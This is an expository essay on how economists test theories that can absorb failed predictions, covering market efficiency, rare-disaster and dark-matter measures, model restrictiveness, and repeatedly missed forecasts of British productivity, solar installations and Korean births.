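In finance, Duhem's problem arises in the debate about whether markets are efficient. In 1970, Eugene Fama defined an efficient market as one whose prices fully reflect the available information. Investors in such a market should not be able to earn more than a normal return by trading on public news. Testing this requires an estimate of the normal return, which depends on a model of how much extra return investors demand for bearing risk. If investors appear to earn more than that estimate, the market may be inefficient or the model may be wrong. Fama called this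 the joint hypothesis problem and concluded that nobody can test efficiency by itself.

The standard model at the time gave

expected return = safe rate + beta × (market return − safe rate)

where beta measures how strongly a share moves with the whole market. Suppose the safe rate is 3%, the market returns 9%, and a group of cheap shares has a beta of 1. They should return 9%, but over several decades they return 12%. Investors may have undervalued them, or they may carry a risk that beta doesn't measure. The extra three points fit both explanations equally well.

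Cheap shares did in fact outperform in this way. In 1993 Fama and Kenneth French added two more sources of return to the model, one for small companies and one for companies whose shares are cheap relative to their accounting value, and interpreted both as rewards for risk. Josef Lakonishok, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued instead that investors had been too gloomy about unfashionable companies. They checked whether cheap shares did especially badly in recessions and falling markets, as risky investments should, and found little sign that they did. A supporter of efficient markets can still say the relevant risk was different, but should then name it.

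The problem is much smaller over short periods. A normal return of 9% a year is less than 0.04% per trading day. If a share jumps by 20% on news of a takeover bid and stays at the new price, an error of three percentage points in the annual normal return makes almost no difference. Fama regarded studies of such events as the cleanest evidence for market efficiency.

Sometimes prices are wrong under any model of risk. In March 2000 the technology company 3Com sold a small part of its subsidiary Palm to the public, and planned to give its own shareholders about 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share later that year. A 3Com share should therefore have cost at least as much as 1.5 Palm shares. But at the end of the first day, 1.5 Palm shares cost more than $140 and a 3Com share cost $82. The gap lasted because very few investors could borrow Palm shares to bet against them.

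### Disasters that hardly ever happen

American shares have returned about five percentage points a year more than safe investments since 1929. People's consumption normally varies too little to justify such a large reward, unless they are extraordinarily afraid of risk. Thomas Rietz suggested in 1988 that investors fear an economic catastrophe that happens to be missing from the data, and Robert Barro revived the idea in 2006.

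A lack of disasters is weak evidence against this theory. If a disaster has a 0.07% chance of happening each year, there is a 94% chance of seeing none in 83 years. Later versions let the probability change over time, so a fall in share prices can mean investors have become more worried about a disaster. Nobody observes that probability, and an economist who infers it from share prices can explain any fall in this way.

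Barro counted economic collapses in many countries during the twentieth century and estimated that one began with a probability of about 1.7% a year, with output per person falling by between 15% and 64%. Because this evidence didn't come from share prices, it is a proper test of the auxiliary assumption, provided that American investors faced roughly the same risks as people in wartime Germany or Japan.

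### Measuring "dark matter"

The economist John Campbell called rare disasters "dark matter for economists", because they are hard to observe but the model needs them. Chen, Dou and Kogan (2019), in *Measuring “Dark Matter” in Asset Pricing Models*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2024, turned the phrase into a number. Their calculation has four steps:

1. Divide the model into a baseline part, which describes consumption or dividends, and a pricing part, which says what shares should cost as a result.
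2. Work out how precisely the baseline data alone can determine the numbers that both parts use, such as the probability of a disaster.
3. Work out how precisely one could determine them by also using share prices and assuming that the pricing part is true.
4. Divide the first variance by the second and subtract 1. If there are several numbers, use the combination that gives the largest result.

To illustrate the result, suppose a share's dividends grow at an average rate g, and investors discount future dividends at 3% a year. The share should then cost (1 + g) ÷ (0.03 − g) times its dividend, which is 33 times with no growth and 46 times with growth of 0.8%. If dividend growth typically varies by four percentage points from year to year, even a century of dividend data can't distinguish these two growth rates with confidence. The share price could be used to tell them apart, but only by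 assuming that the formula is correct.

Chen and colleagues calculate a dark matter measure of 84 for this example, so you would need about 85 times as many years of dividends to learn as much about growth as the price seems to reveal. They also show that the formula is very hard to refute. If its average price were wrong by six standard errors, normally a glaring failure, the best test would detect the error less than one time in ten.

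They then fitted a rare-disaster model to American data for 1929–2011. Many combinations of numbers match the average return on shares, and these four are all just about compatible with the consumption data:

| Risk aversion | Chance of disaster per year | Average fall in consumption (log terms) | Dark matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.31% | 38% | 17,800 |
| 3 | 3.96% | 29% | 74 |
| 24 | 0.07% | 11% | 560 |
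| 24 | 1.81% | 7% | 1.5 |

The version in the top row would need about one and a half million years of consumption data to match how informative share prices appear to be. The version in the bottom row has almost no dark matter, but it assumes very timid investors. Someone with a risk aversion of 24 would give up 7% of their consumption to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing 10% of it, compared with only 1.5% for someone with a risk aversion of 3.

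In another group of models, investors worry about small but very long-lasting changes in the growth and volatility of consumption. In a standard version of this long-run-risk model, a change in volatility takes about 58 years to fade by half, and the dark matter measure is 196. Chen and colleagues tried another version in which it takes less than three years and investors are more risk-averse. This version matched average returns about as well, and the measure fell to 21. They got a similar result with a model in which the probability of disaster varies. Making that probability less persistent cut the measure from about 1,490 to 81.

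In their simulations, versions with more dark matter were harder to reject when wrong, and their fit deteriorated more on new data. For such models, estimating the baseline numbers without share prices and adding prices afterwards worked better, even though it fitted the original data less well. The equivalent for the Phillips curve would be to estimate u* from job vacancies before looking at inflation.

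A modeller can lower the score by leaving more of the pricing part adjustable. When Chen and colleagues fixed investors' preferences in advance, the score for the standard long-run-risk model rose from 196 to 357,000. They therefore recommend comparing only different versions of the same model. They also have to assume that the baseline part is correct. A high score doesn't make a model false, since Pauli's neutrino couldn't be observed when he proposed it in 1930 but was later detected.

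### Counting what a theory allows

The game theorist Reinhard Selten proposed a measure in 1991 that can compare quite different theories:

score = share of outcomes predicted correctly − share of possible outcomes allowed

Suppose everyone agrees that inflation can change by −3 to +3 percentage points in a year, and three forecasters each have a ten-year record.

| Forecast | Share of possible outcomes allowed | Correct | Score |
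|---|---|---|---|
| Anything may happen | 1.00 | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| Inflation will not fall | 0.50 | 8 of 10 | 0.30 |
| Inflation will rise by at most 0.6 points | 0.10 | 5 of 10 | 0.40 |

The third forecaster was wrong half the time but still gets the best score, because the forecast was so unlikely to be right by luck.

The economist who changes u* after every miss can also be scored. With unemployment at 4%, the equation rules out only a fall in inflation of more than two points, so it allows five-sixths of the possible outcomes. It is never wrong, and it scores 0.17. If the judges widen the range of possible changes in inflation to between −10 and +10 points, the equation allows only 60% of the outcomes and its score rises to 0.40, even though the economist's prediction hasn't changed.

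Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, points out another weakness in Selten's measure. Many theories are formulas with a few adjustable numbers. If a formula has one adjustable number and forecasts inflation in each of two years, varying that number traces a curve through the square of possible outcomes. A curve has no area, so the theory counts as perfectly strict under Selten's measure, even if the curve passes close to every point in the square.

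### Fitting made-up data

Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, measure how closely a model can fit made-up data. They generate random patterns that meet a few basic conditions, for instance that people prefer more money to less. They fit the model to each pattern and divide its error by that of a crude benchmark. The average of these ratios is the model's restrictiveness. A model that can fit every pattern scores 0, and a model that usually does no better than the benchmark scores 1.

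A useless model can also be restrictive, so they report a second number for how well the model predicts real data:

completeness = (benchmark error − model error) ÷ (benchmark error − smallest possible error)

Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, explains why the smallest possible error matters. If people give different answers when they see the same gamble twice, no theory based only on the gamble can predict their answers perfectly. A large error might therefore mean that the theory is flawed, or that no theory could do better with the same information.

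One test used experiments in which people named the guaranteed sum they valued as much as a gamble. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed, says that people dislike risk and misjudge probabilities. The version tested has three adjustable numbers. Using each gamble's average payout to predict the sums, as a benchmark, gave an error of 98.3. Prospect theory's error was 63.8, and the lowest possible error was 61.9. Prospect theory was therefore 95% complete, meaning that it achieved 95% of the possible reduction in error from the benchmark.

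But it was also 71% complete, on average, with the made-up answers, so it would have had much of its success whatever people had said. A second test used people's first moves in simple games. One model, the cognitive hierarchy, assumes that players differ in how many steps ahead they reason. Another, logit level-1, assumes that all players respond as if their opponent moves at random, and that they sometimes make mistakes.

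| Model | Adjustable numbers | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | 3 | 95% | 0.29 |
| Prospect theory, misjudged probabilities only | 2 | 91% | 0.49 |
| Expected utility (dislike of risk only) | 1 | 18% | 0.81 |
| Cognitive hierarchy | 1 | 44% | 0.92 |
| Logit level-1 | 1 | 73% | 0.93 |

Logit level-1's 73% completeness on real games is good evidence that it describes something about how people play, because it never reached 28% on the made-up games. Comparing completeness alone makes it look worse than prospect theory. According to the published version, *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?* (2026), other researchers have since applied the measure to bargaining, consumer demand and reactions to information.

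A Phillips curve with a different u* every year would score close to 0 on this scale because it can match almost any made-up history of inflation. It would score much higher if u* were constant.

### Which patterns count as possible?

Like Selten's measure, restrictiveness depends on what data researchers choose to make up. When Fudenberg and colleagues slightly changed how they drew the random answers, prospect theory's score varied between 0.17 and 0.41. With gambles that had three possible prizes instead of two, it was 0.50. None of these scores makes prospect theory look strict, but readers would get quite different impressions from a critic who reported only the lowest and a supporter who reported only the highest.

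Pure noise seems a neutral choice of data for testing how much a model can fit. Computer scientists use a measure called Rademacher complexity, which is based on how well a model can match a series of coin tosses. Suppose a forecaster claims that the stock market either rises every year or falls every year, without saying which. Each correct year scores +1, each wrong year scores −1, and the forecaster picks the better version afterwards. If coin tosses decide the market's direction, the score per year averages 0.375 over four years and about 0.08 over a hundred. A forecaster who can choose separately for each year always scores 1.

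Ellis and Neff (2026), in *Model Complexity and Restrictiveness*, proved that this measure is a special case of restrictiveness, apart from a change of scale. The link is useful because Rademacher complexity also limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on the data it was fitted to. With unlimited data, though, the score shrinks to zero for every yes-or-no theory that is falsifiable in a fairly mild sense, as it does for the stock market forecaster. Fitting two such theories to noise then can't show which is stricter. To separate them, Ellis and Neff suggest making up data that one theory allows and the other forbids, but choosing that data again requires judgement.

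### Scoring the forecaster as well as the formula

Economists usually consider some values of a parameter more plausible than others, and Einsiedler counts those judgments as part of the theory. She draws parameter values at random from the range that earlier studies support, instead of choosing the values that fit best. Her method keeps fit and flexibility separate, whereas the marginal likelihood combines them in one figure.

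On the same kind of gambles, the formulas alone ruled out little, and the ranges from earlier studies ruled out most of what remained. Under these conditions, prospect theory kept 66% of its fitted completeness, and expected utility kept 85% of a much smaller amount. A third theory, in which people especially dislike disappointing results, kept only 3%, so almost all of its apparent success had come from adjusting it to the data. A forecaster who names a value for u* in advance makes the Phillips curve stricter in the same way, without changing the equation.

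A reader can't tell from the finished formula how many others its author could have chosen. Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026) tested this in *Could It Have Fit Anything?* with two procedures built on the same language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. In one, the model wrote a prediction program in a single attempt, while in the other it could run code and revise its program up to twenty times. On real answers to questions about gambles, both procedures were about 99% complete and always chose formulas from the same family as prospect theory.

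The two procedures behaved very differently on made-up answers. After seeing 100 examples, the single attempt had a restrictiveness of 0.33 and the procedure with revisions only 0.03. The single attempt kept to the usual family of formulas in 92% of cases. The procedure with revisions did so in only 10%, because it switched to something else whenever those formulas fitted badly. Someone who saw only the programs for the real data would have had no reason to suspect this difference. Similarly, when an economist tries hundreds of equations and publishes one, someone who sees only that equation has no reason to suspect how flexible the search was.

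An economist who fixes u* at 5%, misses, and then fixes it at 4% the following year has a strict model both times. Each version would score well for restrictiveness, even if the economist would have replaced it after any miss. To detect this, a critic could apply the economist's whole procedure, including the rule for revising u*, to a set of invented inflation histories. If the economist would keep the core claim in every one, then keeping it after the real history provides very little evidence for it.

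## Trend lines that are redrawn after each miss

A forecaster who expects growth to return to its long-run trend can miss for years while changing only the forecast's starting point. An economist who revises u*, the natural rate of unemployment, after a failed inflation forecast at least has to defend a new estimate.

### The return-to-trend formula

Many growth forecasts follow some version of this rule:

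next year's growth = this year's growth + k × (long-run rate − this year's growth)

The number k, between 0 and 1, is the share of the gap that closes each year. Suppose productivity grew by 0.5% this year, the forecaster takes 2% to be the long-run rate, and k is 0.4. If growth in fact stays at 0.5%, the forecasts miss by more the further ahead they look:

| Years ahead | Forecast growth | Actual growth | Forecast error (points) |
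|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.5% | −0.6 |
| 2 | 1.5% | 0.5% | −1.0 |
| 3 | 1.7% | 0.5% | −1.2 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.5% | −1.3 |
| 5 | 1.9% | 0.5% | −1.4 |

After five years, productivity is about 5% lower than the forecaster expected. As long as growth stays constant, the error h years ahead is

forecast error = −(1 − (1 − k)ʰ) × (long-run rate − actual rate)

so it has the same sign at every horizon. A year later the forecaster enters the latest figure, which is 0.5% again, and gets the same five forecasts with the dates moved on by a year.

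The forecaster can lower the forecasts by cutting either the assumed long-run rate or k. Cutting the long-run rate reduces the error at every horizon, while cutting k postpones the predicted recovery. With k at 0.1, the forecast for the fifth year falls from 1.9% to 1.1%, but the forecaster still believes that growth will eventually return to 2%, and nothing that happens in the next five years is likely to test that belief.

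Forecasters are often right to expect a return to the old trend. A factory that loses a month's production to a flood doesn't lose a month every year, and a forecaster who assumed it would might do worse than one who expected a full recovery. But it's hard to tell a long temporary slump from a new trend. If growth typically varies by about a percentage point from year to year, a few years of data are enough to distinguish an average of 2% from one of 0.5%, but distinguishing 1.3% from 1.0% takes more than forty years. Even the larger difference won't persuade someone who thinks all of those years were abnormal.

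### British productivity

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), set up by the British government in 2010 to produce independent forecasts, has had to make this judgement repeatedly. Output per hour worked grew by a little over 2% a year in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis and by about 0.5% a year in the decade after it, on the figures available until recently. The assumed trend affects forecast tax revenue, and Thwaites and Christensen (2025) calculated in *Trend setters* that cutting it by 0.2 percentage points would leave a £14 billion shortfall in the public finances by 2029–30.

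| OBR forecast | Assumed growth in output per hour |
|---|---|
| Early 2010s | Back to about 2.2% a year, on a date that kept moving |
| March 2016 | 2.0% by the end of the five-year forecast |
| November 2017 | 1.2% by the end of the forecast, 2.0% eventually |
| March 2020 | About 1.1% on average over the forecast, 1.5% eventually |
| March 2025 | About 1¼% in the medium term |
| November 2025 | 1.0% in the medium term |
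| October 2026 | 1.1% in 2031 |

The OBR at first blamed the slowdown mainly on damage to the banking system, which it expected to recover. *Forecasting potential output* (2022) recounts that the OBR responded to disappointing figures by first delaying the forecast return to pre-crisis growth, and only later abandoning it. According to the Resolution Foundation (2017), a think tank, the OBR gave more weight to the years since the crisis in March 2016, when it replaced the old trend with an average of pre-crisis and post-crisis growth, weighted by the length of each period. Because the pre-crisis period was longer, this lowered the growth assumption only to 2.0%.

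The misses continued. Public Finance's *OBR budget revises down productivity growth forecast for UK* reported in October 2017 that productivity growth had averaged 0.2% over the previous five years, while the OBR's March forecast was that it would rise to 1.8% by 2021. Public Finance's *UK economic outlook takes a ‘gloomy turn’* (2017) reports that in November the chancellor, Philip Hammond, told MPs that the OBR had assumed a return to about 2% at each of the last sixteen budgets and similar statements. The sixteen forecasts show how long the OBR kept that assumption, but they aren't sixteen independent failures, because they overlapped and all relied on it.

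The OBR's *Overview of the November 2017 Economic and fiscal outlook* (2017) attributed that month's large cut to a reassessment of the weakness since the crisis. In terms of the formula, though, the OBR mostly reduced k. It lowered average growth over the first four years of the forecast from 1.7% to 0.9%, but kept the eventual 2.0% and postponed it until well beyond the five years that anyone would check. The Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS, 2017) thought the new path was about as likely to be too optimistic as too pessimistic. That was fair for the five-year forecast, but nobody could say the same with much confidence about the 2.0%, which the OBR dropped in March 2020.

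By March 2025 the OBR (2025) was describing its successive forecasts as too optimistic. It now assumed that productivity growth not due to extra equipment would end up halfway between its pre-crisis and post-crisis averages. In November it abandoned that assumption too and cut its forecast of productivity growth from 1.3% to 1.0%.

The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025) explains this cut in more detail than the earlier ones. Growth had stayed weak several years after the pandemic and the energy crisis, which made a strong rebound less likely. Rapid growth in trade had probably helped productivity before 2008, but Brexit and new tariffs were now holding trade back. The OBR doubted that finance, manufacturing and information technology would contribute as much as before, and it expected an ageing population to draw more workers into health and social care, where productivity is lower.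 It still forecast that growth would recover somewhat from its recent rate, as old shocks faded and artificial intelligence added an estimated 0.2 percentage points a year.

These reasons make the new assumption easier to test than an unexplained 1.0% would be, and some early figures go against them. According to the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), output per worker in information and communication grew by 7.6% a year between late 2024 and mid-2026, compared with 5.6% in the years before the pandemic. In manufacturing it grew by 1.9%, up from 0.5%. Growth in finance did slow, to 0.3%. A year and a half of data on single industries proves little, but if productivity in the first two keeps growing this quickly, the OBR will have to withdraw part of its explanation.

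### Did the OBR wait too long?

In *The Missing Link*, Chadha (2023) blamed the OBR's errors largely on its method, which relied on "the statistical quirk of expecting a return to the mean rate of growth" instead of an analysis of what was happening to productivity. Chadha was then writing for the National Institute of Economic and Social Research (NIESR), another forecaster. Because of the errors, debt did not fall as planned, so chancellors tightened their budgets, often by cutting public investment that might have raised productivity.

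But it's hard to forecast a trend without using some average. Chadha points out that the Bank of England's much lower assumption, 0.5–0.6% a year, was basically a recent average too. NIESR kept a trend of 1.4–1.6% for growth in total output in its own model, although Chadha saw little prospect of reaching it before the next election under current policies. The dispute is partly about which years to average. Thirty years of growth at 2.2% and fifteen at 0.5% average 1.6% if every year counts equally, 1.35% if each period counts equally, and 0.5% if only the recent period counts.

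The OBR also had good reasons to wait before cutting its productivity trend. Thwaites and Christensen thought a cut was overdue by 2025, but argued that productivity figures are so erratic, and so often revised, that forecasters are right to change the trend rarely. IPPR's *Navigating in the fog* called a cut premature, since the latest data matched the OBR's expectations and a mistake would be expensive. Other forecasters were no better at predicting the slowdown. City AM's *Make the OBR boring again* judged the OBR's record no worse than those of the Bank of England, the International Monetary Fund and the OECD.

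The OBR's forecasts of total output were close to unbiased outside major shocks. It overestimated output per hour and underestimated hours worked, and the two errors roughly cancelled. Whether its forecasts seemed fairly good or terrible therefore depended on whether someone looked only at output or only at productivity.

In September 2026 the Office for National Statistics (ONS) published a new estimate of working hours, which changed its productivity figures. Its earlier estimate relied on survey responses, which for several years had implied that full-time employees took less holiday than the legal minimum. The new estimate included more holiday and fewer hours worked, so the same output meant higher productivity. *Introducing our improved measure of productivity* (Taylor, 2026) puts average productivity growth for 2009–2019 at 1.3% a year, revised up from 0.7%.

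A forecast of 2.2% throughout that decade would therefore have been too high by 0.9 points a year instead of 1.5. The OBR notes that its old forecasts now look less over-optimistic in some years. They were still too high, and the revision doesn't justify a decision made in 2014 or 2017, because nobody had the new figures then.

The revision casts more doubt on the latest cut. The Resolution Foundation's *Revision of labour* notes that the OBR's new assumption now looks lower than the average since the crisis. After fifteen years of being too optimistic, the OBR may have become too pessimistic just before the data improved. *Q3 2026* (McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles, 2026) reports that output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.5% higher than a year earlier and 8.8% higher than in 2019, or about 1.2% a year since then.

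The OBR's October 2026 forecast came too early to use the new figures. It projects trend productivity growth of 0.7% in 2027, held down by energy prices, and 1.1% in 2031. The small increase over the previous year's 1.0% comes from higher business investment, and the OBR did not change its underlying judgement. It argues that output per worker matters more for tax revenue, and the revision raised average growth in that measure for 2010–2024 only from 0.6% to 0.7%. This is a reasonable defence. If productivity grows by 1.1% and average hours shrink by about 0.2% a year, as the OBR expects, output per worker will grow by roughly 0.9%, which is still a modest improvement on the past.

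### Solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, made the opposite mistake with solar power. Most readers of its annual World Energy Outlook treat the scenario based on governments' existing and announced policies as the main one. That scenario has repeatedly shown the solar industry's rapid growth ending soon.

| Outlook | Solar power in the main scenario | What happened |
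|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 180 gigawatts in total by 2024 | The world reached this in early 2015 |
| 2017 | About 74 gigawatts added per year, on average, until 2040 | Nearly 100 gigawatts added in 2017 and more than 400 in 2023 |
| 2023 | 500 gigawatts added in 2030 | About 550 gigawatts added in 2024 |

The world had already installed about 74 gigawatts in 2016, so the 2017 outlook in effect extended the latest year's figure for more than two decades. In the return-to-trend formula, this is like assuming that growth in annual installations will drop to zero almost immediately. Installations actually grew by nearly 30% a year between 2016 and 2024. At that rate, a flat line is about 70% too low after five years, whichever year it starts from. Each new outlook began from a higher and more accurate number, but this did not correct the assumed growth rate.

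Expecting a slowdown was reasonable. Spain, Italy and Germany had all cut their subsidies by the early 2010s, and no industry can grow by 30% a year forever. Growth continued because panels became much cheaper and China began installing enormous numbers of them. Installations will level off eventually, and whichever outlook shows a flat line that year will look accurate, but the earlier outlooks will still have been wrong.

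The IEA says its scenarios are descriptions of what would happen under a given set of policies rather than forecasts, and that governments have since adopted more ambitious policies. This defence is logically sound, because "If policies stay as they are, the world will add 74 gigawatts a year" is false only if policies stay as they are and the world adds some other amount. But governments change their energy policies all the time, so the condition almost never holds, and when it doesn't, the number of panels actually installed can't contradict the scenario.

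The defence also doesn't excuse errors in a scenario's assumptions about costs, construction times and how quickly factories can expand, which can be wrong under any policy. The IEA could test this by running an old model again with the policies that governments actually adopted. If the model then gave roughly the right number of panels, policy would explain the miss. If it still gave far too few, something else in the model was wrong.

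The IEA also publishes five-year outlooks for renewable energy that it does call forecasts. The 2019 edition expected the world to add about 700 gigawatts of solar power between 2019 and 2024, and the actual increase was about twice that, even by a conservative count. Policy changes may explain part of this miss too, but the IEA can't excuse it by saying that scenarios are not forecasts.

### South Korean births

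Demographers measure fertility by the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime if she experienced this year's birth rate at every age. In South Korea the figure fell from 1.24 in 2015 to 0.72 in 2023, the lowest of any country of comparable size. Throughout the fall, official projections expected a recovery:

| Published by the national statistics office | Projected low point | Later recovery | Actual rate in the projected low year |
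|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | None after the next few years | 1.38 by 2050 | – |
| 2019 | 0.86 in 2021 | 1.27 by 2040 | 0.81 |
| 2021 | 0.70 in 2024 | 1.21 by 2046 | 0.75 |
| 2023 | 0.65 in 2025 | 1.08 by 2072 | About 0.80 |

The United Nations projected fertility with something close to the return-to-trend formula. In its 2010 projections, fertility rates that had already fallen very low rose gradually, with some random variation, towards 2.1 children per woman, the number that keeps a population stable. Later editions estimated a separate long-run level for each country, but the 2024 edition still showed South Korea's rate climbing to about 1.3 by the end of the century. The US Census Bureau, which also projects other countries' populations, assumed a rebound too, but dropped that assumption in 2024.

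Demographers had good reason to expect birth rates to recover. When women postpone having children, the birth rate falls for as long as the delay keeps growing, even if they end up having just as many. Once the average age at which women give birth stops rising, the rate should recover. This happened in several European countries with very low fertility in the 2000s. The explanation is also testable, because women who had only postponed having children would go on to have them in their thirties and forties.

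In 2024, the year the Census Bureau stopped forecasting a rebound, South Korea's fertility rate rose to 0.75. Provisional figures put it at about 0.80 in 2025. Marriages had increased by almost 15% in 2024, partly because couples held weddings they had postponed during the pandemic. Very few unmarried women in South Korea have children, so the increase in marriages was likely to lead to more births. The unusually large number of women born in the early 1990s also helped raise the number of births, but not the fertility rate, which accounts for the number of women of each age.

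The rise doesn't make the earlier projections accurate. In 2016 the statistics office expected the rate to go up, but by 2025 it was 0.44 below its 2015 level. Planners deciding how many teachers and maternity wards to pay for needed an accurate rate for the decade they were planning, so a forecast of recovery with no date would not have helped them.

The rise provides some evidence for the idea behind the projections, but two years of rises may not outweigh eight years of falls. Suppose someone who believes in a rebound gives each year a 50% chance of a rise, and someone who expects a permanent decline gives it 25%. Each of the eight falls from 2016 to 2023 multiplies the odds on a rebound by two-thirds, and each of the two rises doubles them. After all ten years, the odds are about a sixth of their starting value. This exaggerates the loss, because a fall in one year makes a fall in the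 next more likely on either view.

A better test is whether the rate keeps rising once the backlog of postponed weddings has cleared. To reach the 2019 projection of 1.27 by 2040, the rate would have to rise by about 0.03 a year from 2025. That is no faster than the recent rise, so the long-run part of the projection could still come true. Even then, the statistics office would have been wrong about most of the years in between.

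### Telling learning from evasion

A forecaster who is learning changes the assumed trend, and the errors get smaller or start to fall both above and below the outcome. By this standard, the South Korean statisticians learned something. They cut the eventual level in every edition, and their projected low points went from slightly too high in 2019 to too low in 2021 and 2023, so they may have overcorrected. The IEA raised its solar figures year after year, but a scenario from 2023 still had the same problem as one from 2010.

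A simple learning rule would move the assumed trend a quarter of the way toward actual growth each year. If the assumption started at 2% and growth stayed at 0.5%, the assumption would fall below 1% after four years. The OBR took fifteen years to lower its assumption from 2.2% to 1.0%.

The faster rule would not clearly have served the OBR better, though. Using the old productivity figures, it would have lowered the assumption to near 0.5% by the end of the 2010s, but the ONS has since concluded that growth in that decade was about 1.3%. A rule that adjusts quickly to new data also adjusts quickly to any errors in the data. Still, a fixed rule guards against choosing, after each miss, whichever average is easiest to defend. The OBR has used a return to the pre-crisis rate, a time-weighted average, a delayed return and a halfway point, each reasonable on its own.

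The OBR is more open than most forecasters in other respects. It explains its revisions and, as its *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) describes, reviews its own errors every year to find persistent bias. But Thwaites and Christensen complain that it has never made clear what would lead it to change the trend. They suggest that it should review the assumption annually and publish the result before it starts work on the detailed forecast.

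So far, the OBR has mostly had to respond to bad news. It has promised to consider the new ONS figures before its next forecast, where it can show that it takes good news into account too. It could reasonably leave the trend alone because output per worker has hardly changed, or because one strong year is too little evidence. It would then need to apply the same standard to the next bad year.

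## Predicted events that have not happened yet

The OBR was slow to lower its productivity forecasts, but it published figures for particular years, so anyone could count its misses. Someone who predicts an event without giving a date never has to record a miss.

In November 2010 the Fed announced that it would buy another $600 billion of government bonds to push down long-term interest rates, a policy known as quantitative easing. Twelve days later, in *An Open Letter to Ben Bernanke*, Asness, Boskin and colleagues urged the Fed's chairman to stop. The 23 signatories (24 in one copy) included economists, fund managers, historians and journalists. They wrote that the purchases "risk currency debasement and inflation" and would not create jobs. They also worried that the policy would distort financial markets and make it harder for the Fed to return to normal later. They did not say how much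 inflation they expected, how likely it was, or when it would come.

### Four years later

By the autumn of 2014 inflation was still low and unemployment had fallen from 9.8% to 6.1%. Bloomberg News asked nine of the signatories about the letter, and all nine stood by it.

Some defended the prediction by pointing out that it had no date. The historian Niall Ferguson referred the reporters to an earlier blog post, in which he had told readers to note the word "risk" and "the absence of a date". Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, joked that clever forecasters never give both a number and a date. He then said that core inflation would go above 2%, but that he didn't know when. Core consumer price inflation had already been 2.2% at the end of 2011, and it was 2.1% at the end of 2015, so on that measure his forecast could come true without anything unusual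 happening. Geoffrey Wood, an economist in London, thought that everything had "panned out", but added that economists should be more cautious about timing.

Others said inflation had appeared, but not in consumer prices. James Grant, who publishes a newsletter on interest rates, saw plenty of it "on Wall Street", and the bank analyst Richard Bove pointed to the prices of houses and bonds, which the consumer price index leaves out. Popper would have called this redefining a term. The letter mentioned financial markets, but as a concern separate from inflation. Rising asset prices are also poor evidence for the signatories' view over the Fed's, because the Fed was buying bonds partly to raise those prices, and both sides expected this to work.

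The Manhattan Institute's *We Were Right*, an editorial from around the end of 2013, looked to exchange rates for evidence of the predicted debasement. A dollar bought 6.8 yuan when the letter was being drafted and 6.09 when the editorial appeared. But the Chinese government managed that rate and was letting the yuan rise. Over the same three years, the dollar gained about a quarter against the yen and hardly moved against the euro.

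The editors did better when they wrote about the future. They conceded that standard measures showed no strong inflation, but predicted that it would probably rise once the Fed stopped buying bonds or banks felt confident enough to lend. They gave no date, but people could check the forecast after either event. The Fed stopped buying bonds in October 2014, and bank lending grew steadily in the years that followed. Core inflation was between 1.8% and 2.3% at the end of each of the next five years.

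The nine who gave interviews may not have been typical. Most of the other fourteen declined to comment or didn't reply, and one of the fourteen was the most willing to admit a mistake.

### "We did not make a prediction"

Cliff Asness, who runs the investment firm AQR, had declined to speak to Bloomberg, but he soon published a reply, *The Inflation Imputation*, in RealClearMarkets. His main defence was that a warning of risk is not a prediction. He argued that if the danger of an earthquake is ten times its normal level but still small, an expert should say so, even though the earthquake probably won't happen and the expert will look foolish.

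When a predicted event is rare, a few years without it are only weak evidence against the forecast. Suppose that an expert puts the chance of an earthquake at 1% a year and everyone else puts it at 0.1%. Four years without an earthquake reduce the odds that the expert is right by less than 4%, so it would be silly to mock the expert at that point.

Asness didn't think this excused him completely. He wrote that someone who goes out of their way to warn of a risk is claiming more than that it might happen and less than that it will, so he offered the critics half an apology. A forecaster can express a claim between "might" and "will" by giving a probability, but the letter didn't give one. Asness knew how to do this, since he ended the essay by offering "considerable odds" that the economist Paul Krugman, who had ridiculed the signatories, would continue to be mostly wrong.

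Asness also said he would consider the matter closed when monetary policy was back to historic norms, growth was strong, a normal number of people were working or looking for work, and inflation still hadn't appeared. Few of the other signatories set conditions as definite. By the end of 2019 the economy had been growing for ten years, with low unemployment and no surge in inflation. The monetary policy condition was doubtful, because the Fed still held more than four times as many assets as before the financial crisis. But Asness had not put a number on "historic norms", so a reader could have argued either way.

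### The arithmetic of waiting

When a predicted event has not happened yet, how much that counts against the theory depends on how likely the event was to have happened by now if the theory is true, and how likely if it is false. Suppose someone gives a theory a probability of 0.8, and the event has a 50% chance of happening in each two-year period if the theory is true and a 10% chance if it is false. The probability of two years passing without the event is then 0.5 if the theory is true and 0.9 if it is false. By Bayes' rule, each such period multiplies the odds on the theory by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, so the first one lowers its probability from 0.8 to about 0.69.

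| Quiet years | Odds on the theory | Probability of the theory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 2.22 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 1.23 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

After four years without the predicted event, a supporter can still reasonably think the theory is more likely true than not. That is no longer reasonable after eight years, even though "it hasn't happened yet" is still true.

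This calculation requires the 50% figure. The next table keeps the chance for a false theory at 10% and varies only the chance that the theory's supporters state.

| Chance per two years if the theory is true | After 8 quiet years | After 10 quiet years, then the event |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| 20% | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In the bottom row, the theory gives the event the same chance as its rivals do, so whether the event has happened yet is not evidence for or against the theory relative to them. A forecaster who never states a rate can seem to be making the top row's prediction when the warning is new, and the bottom row's once the event is overdue.

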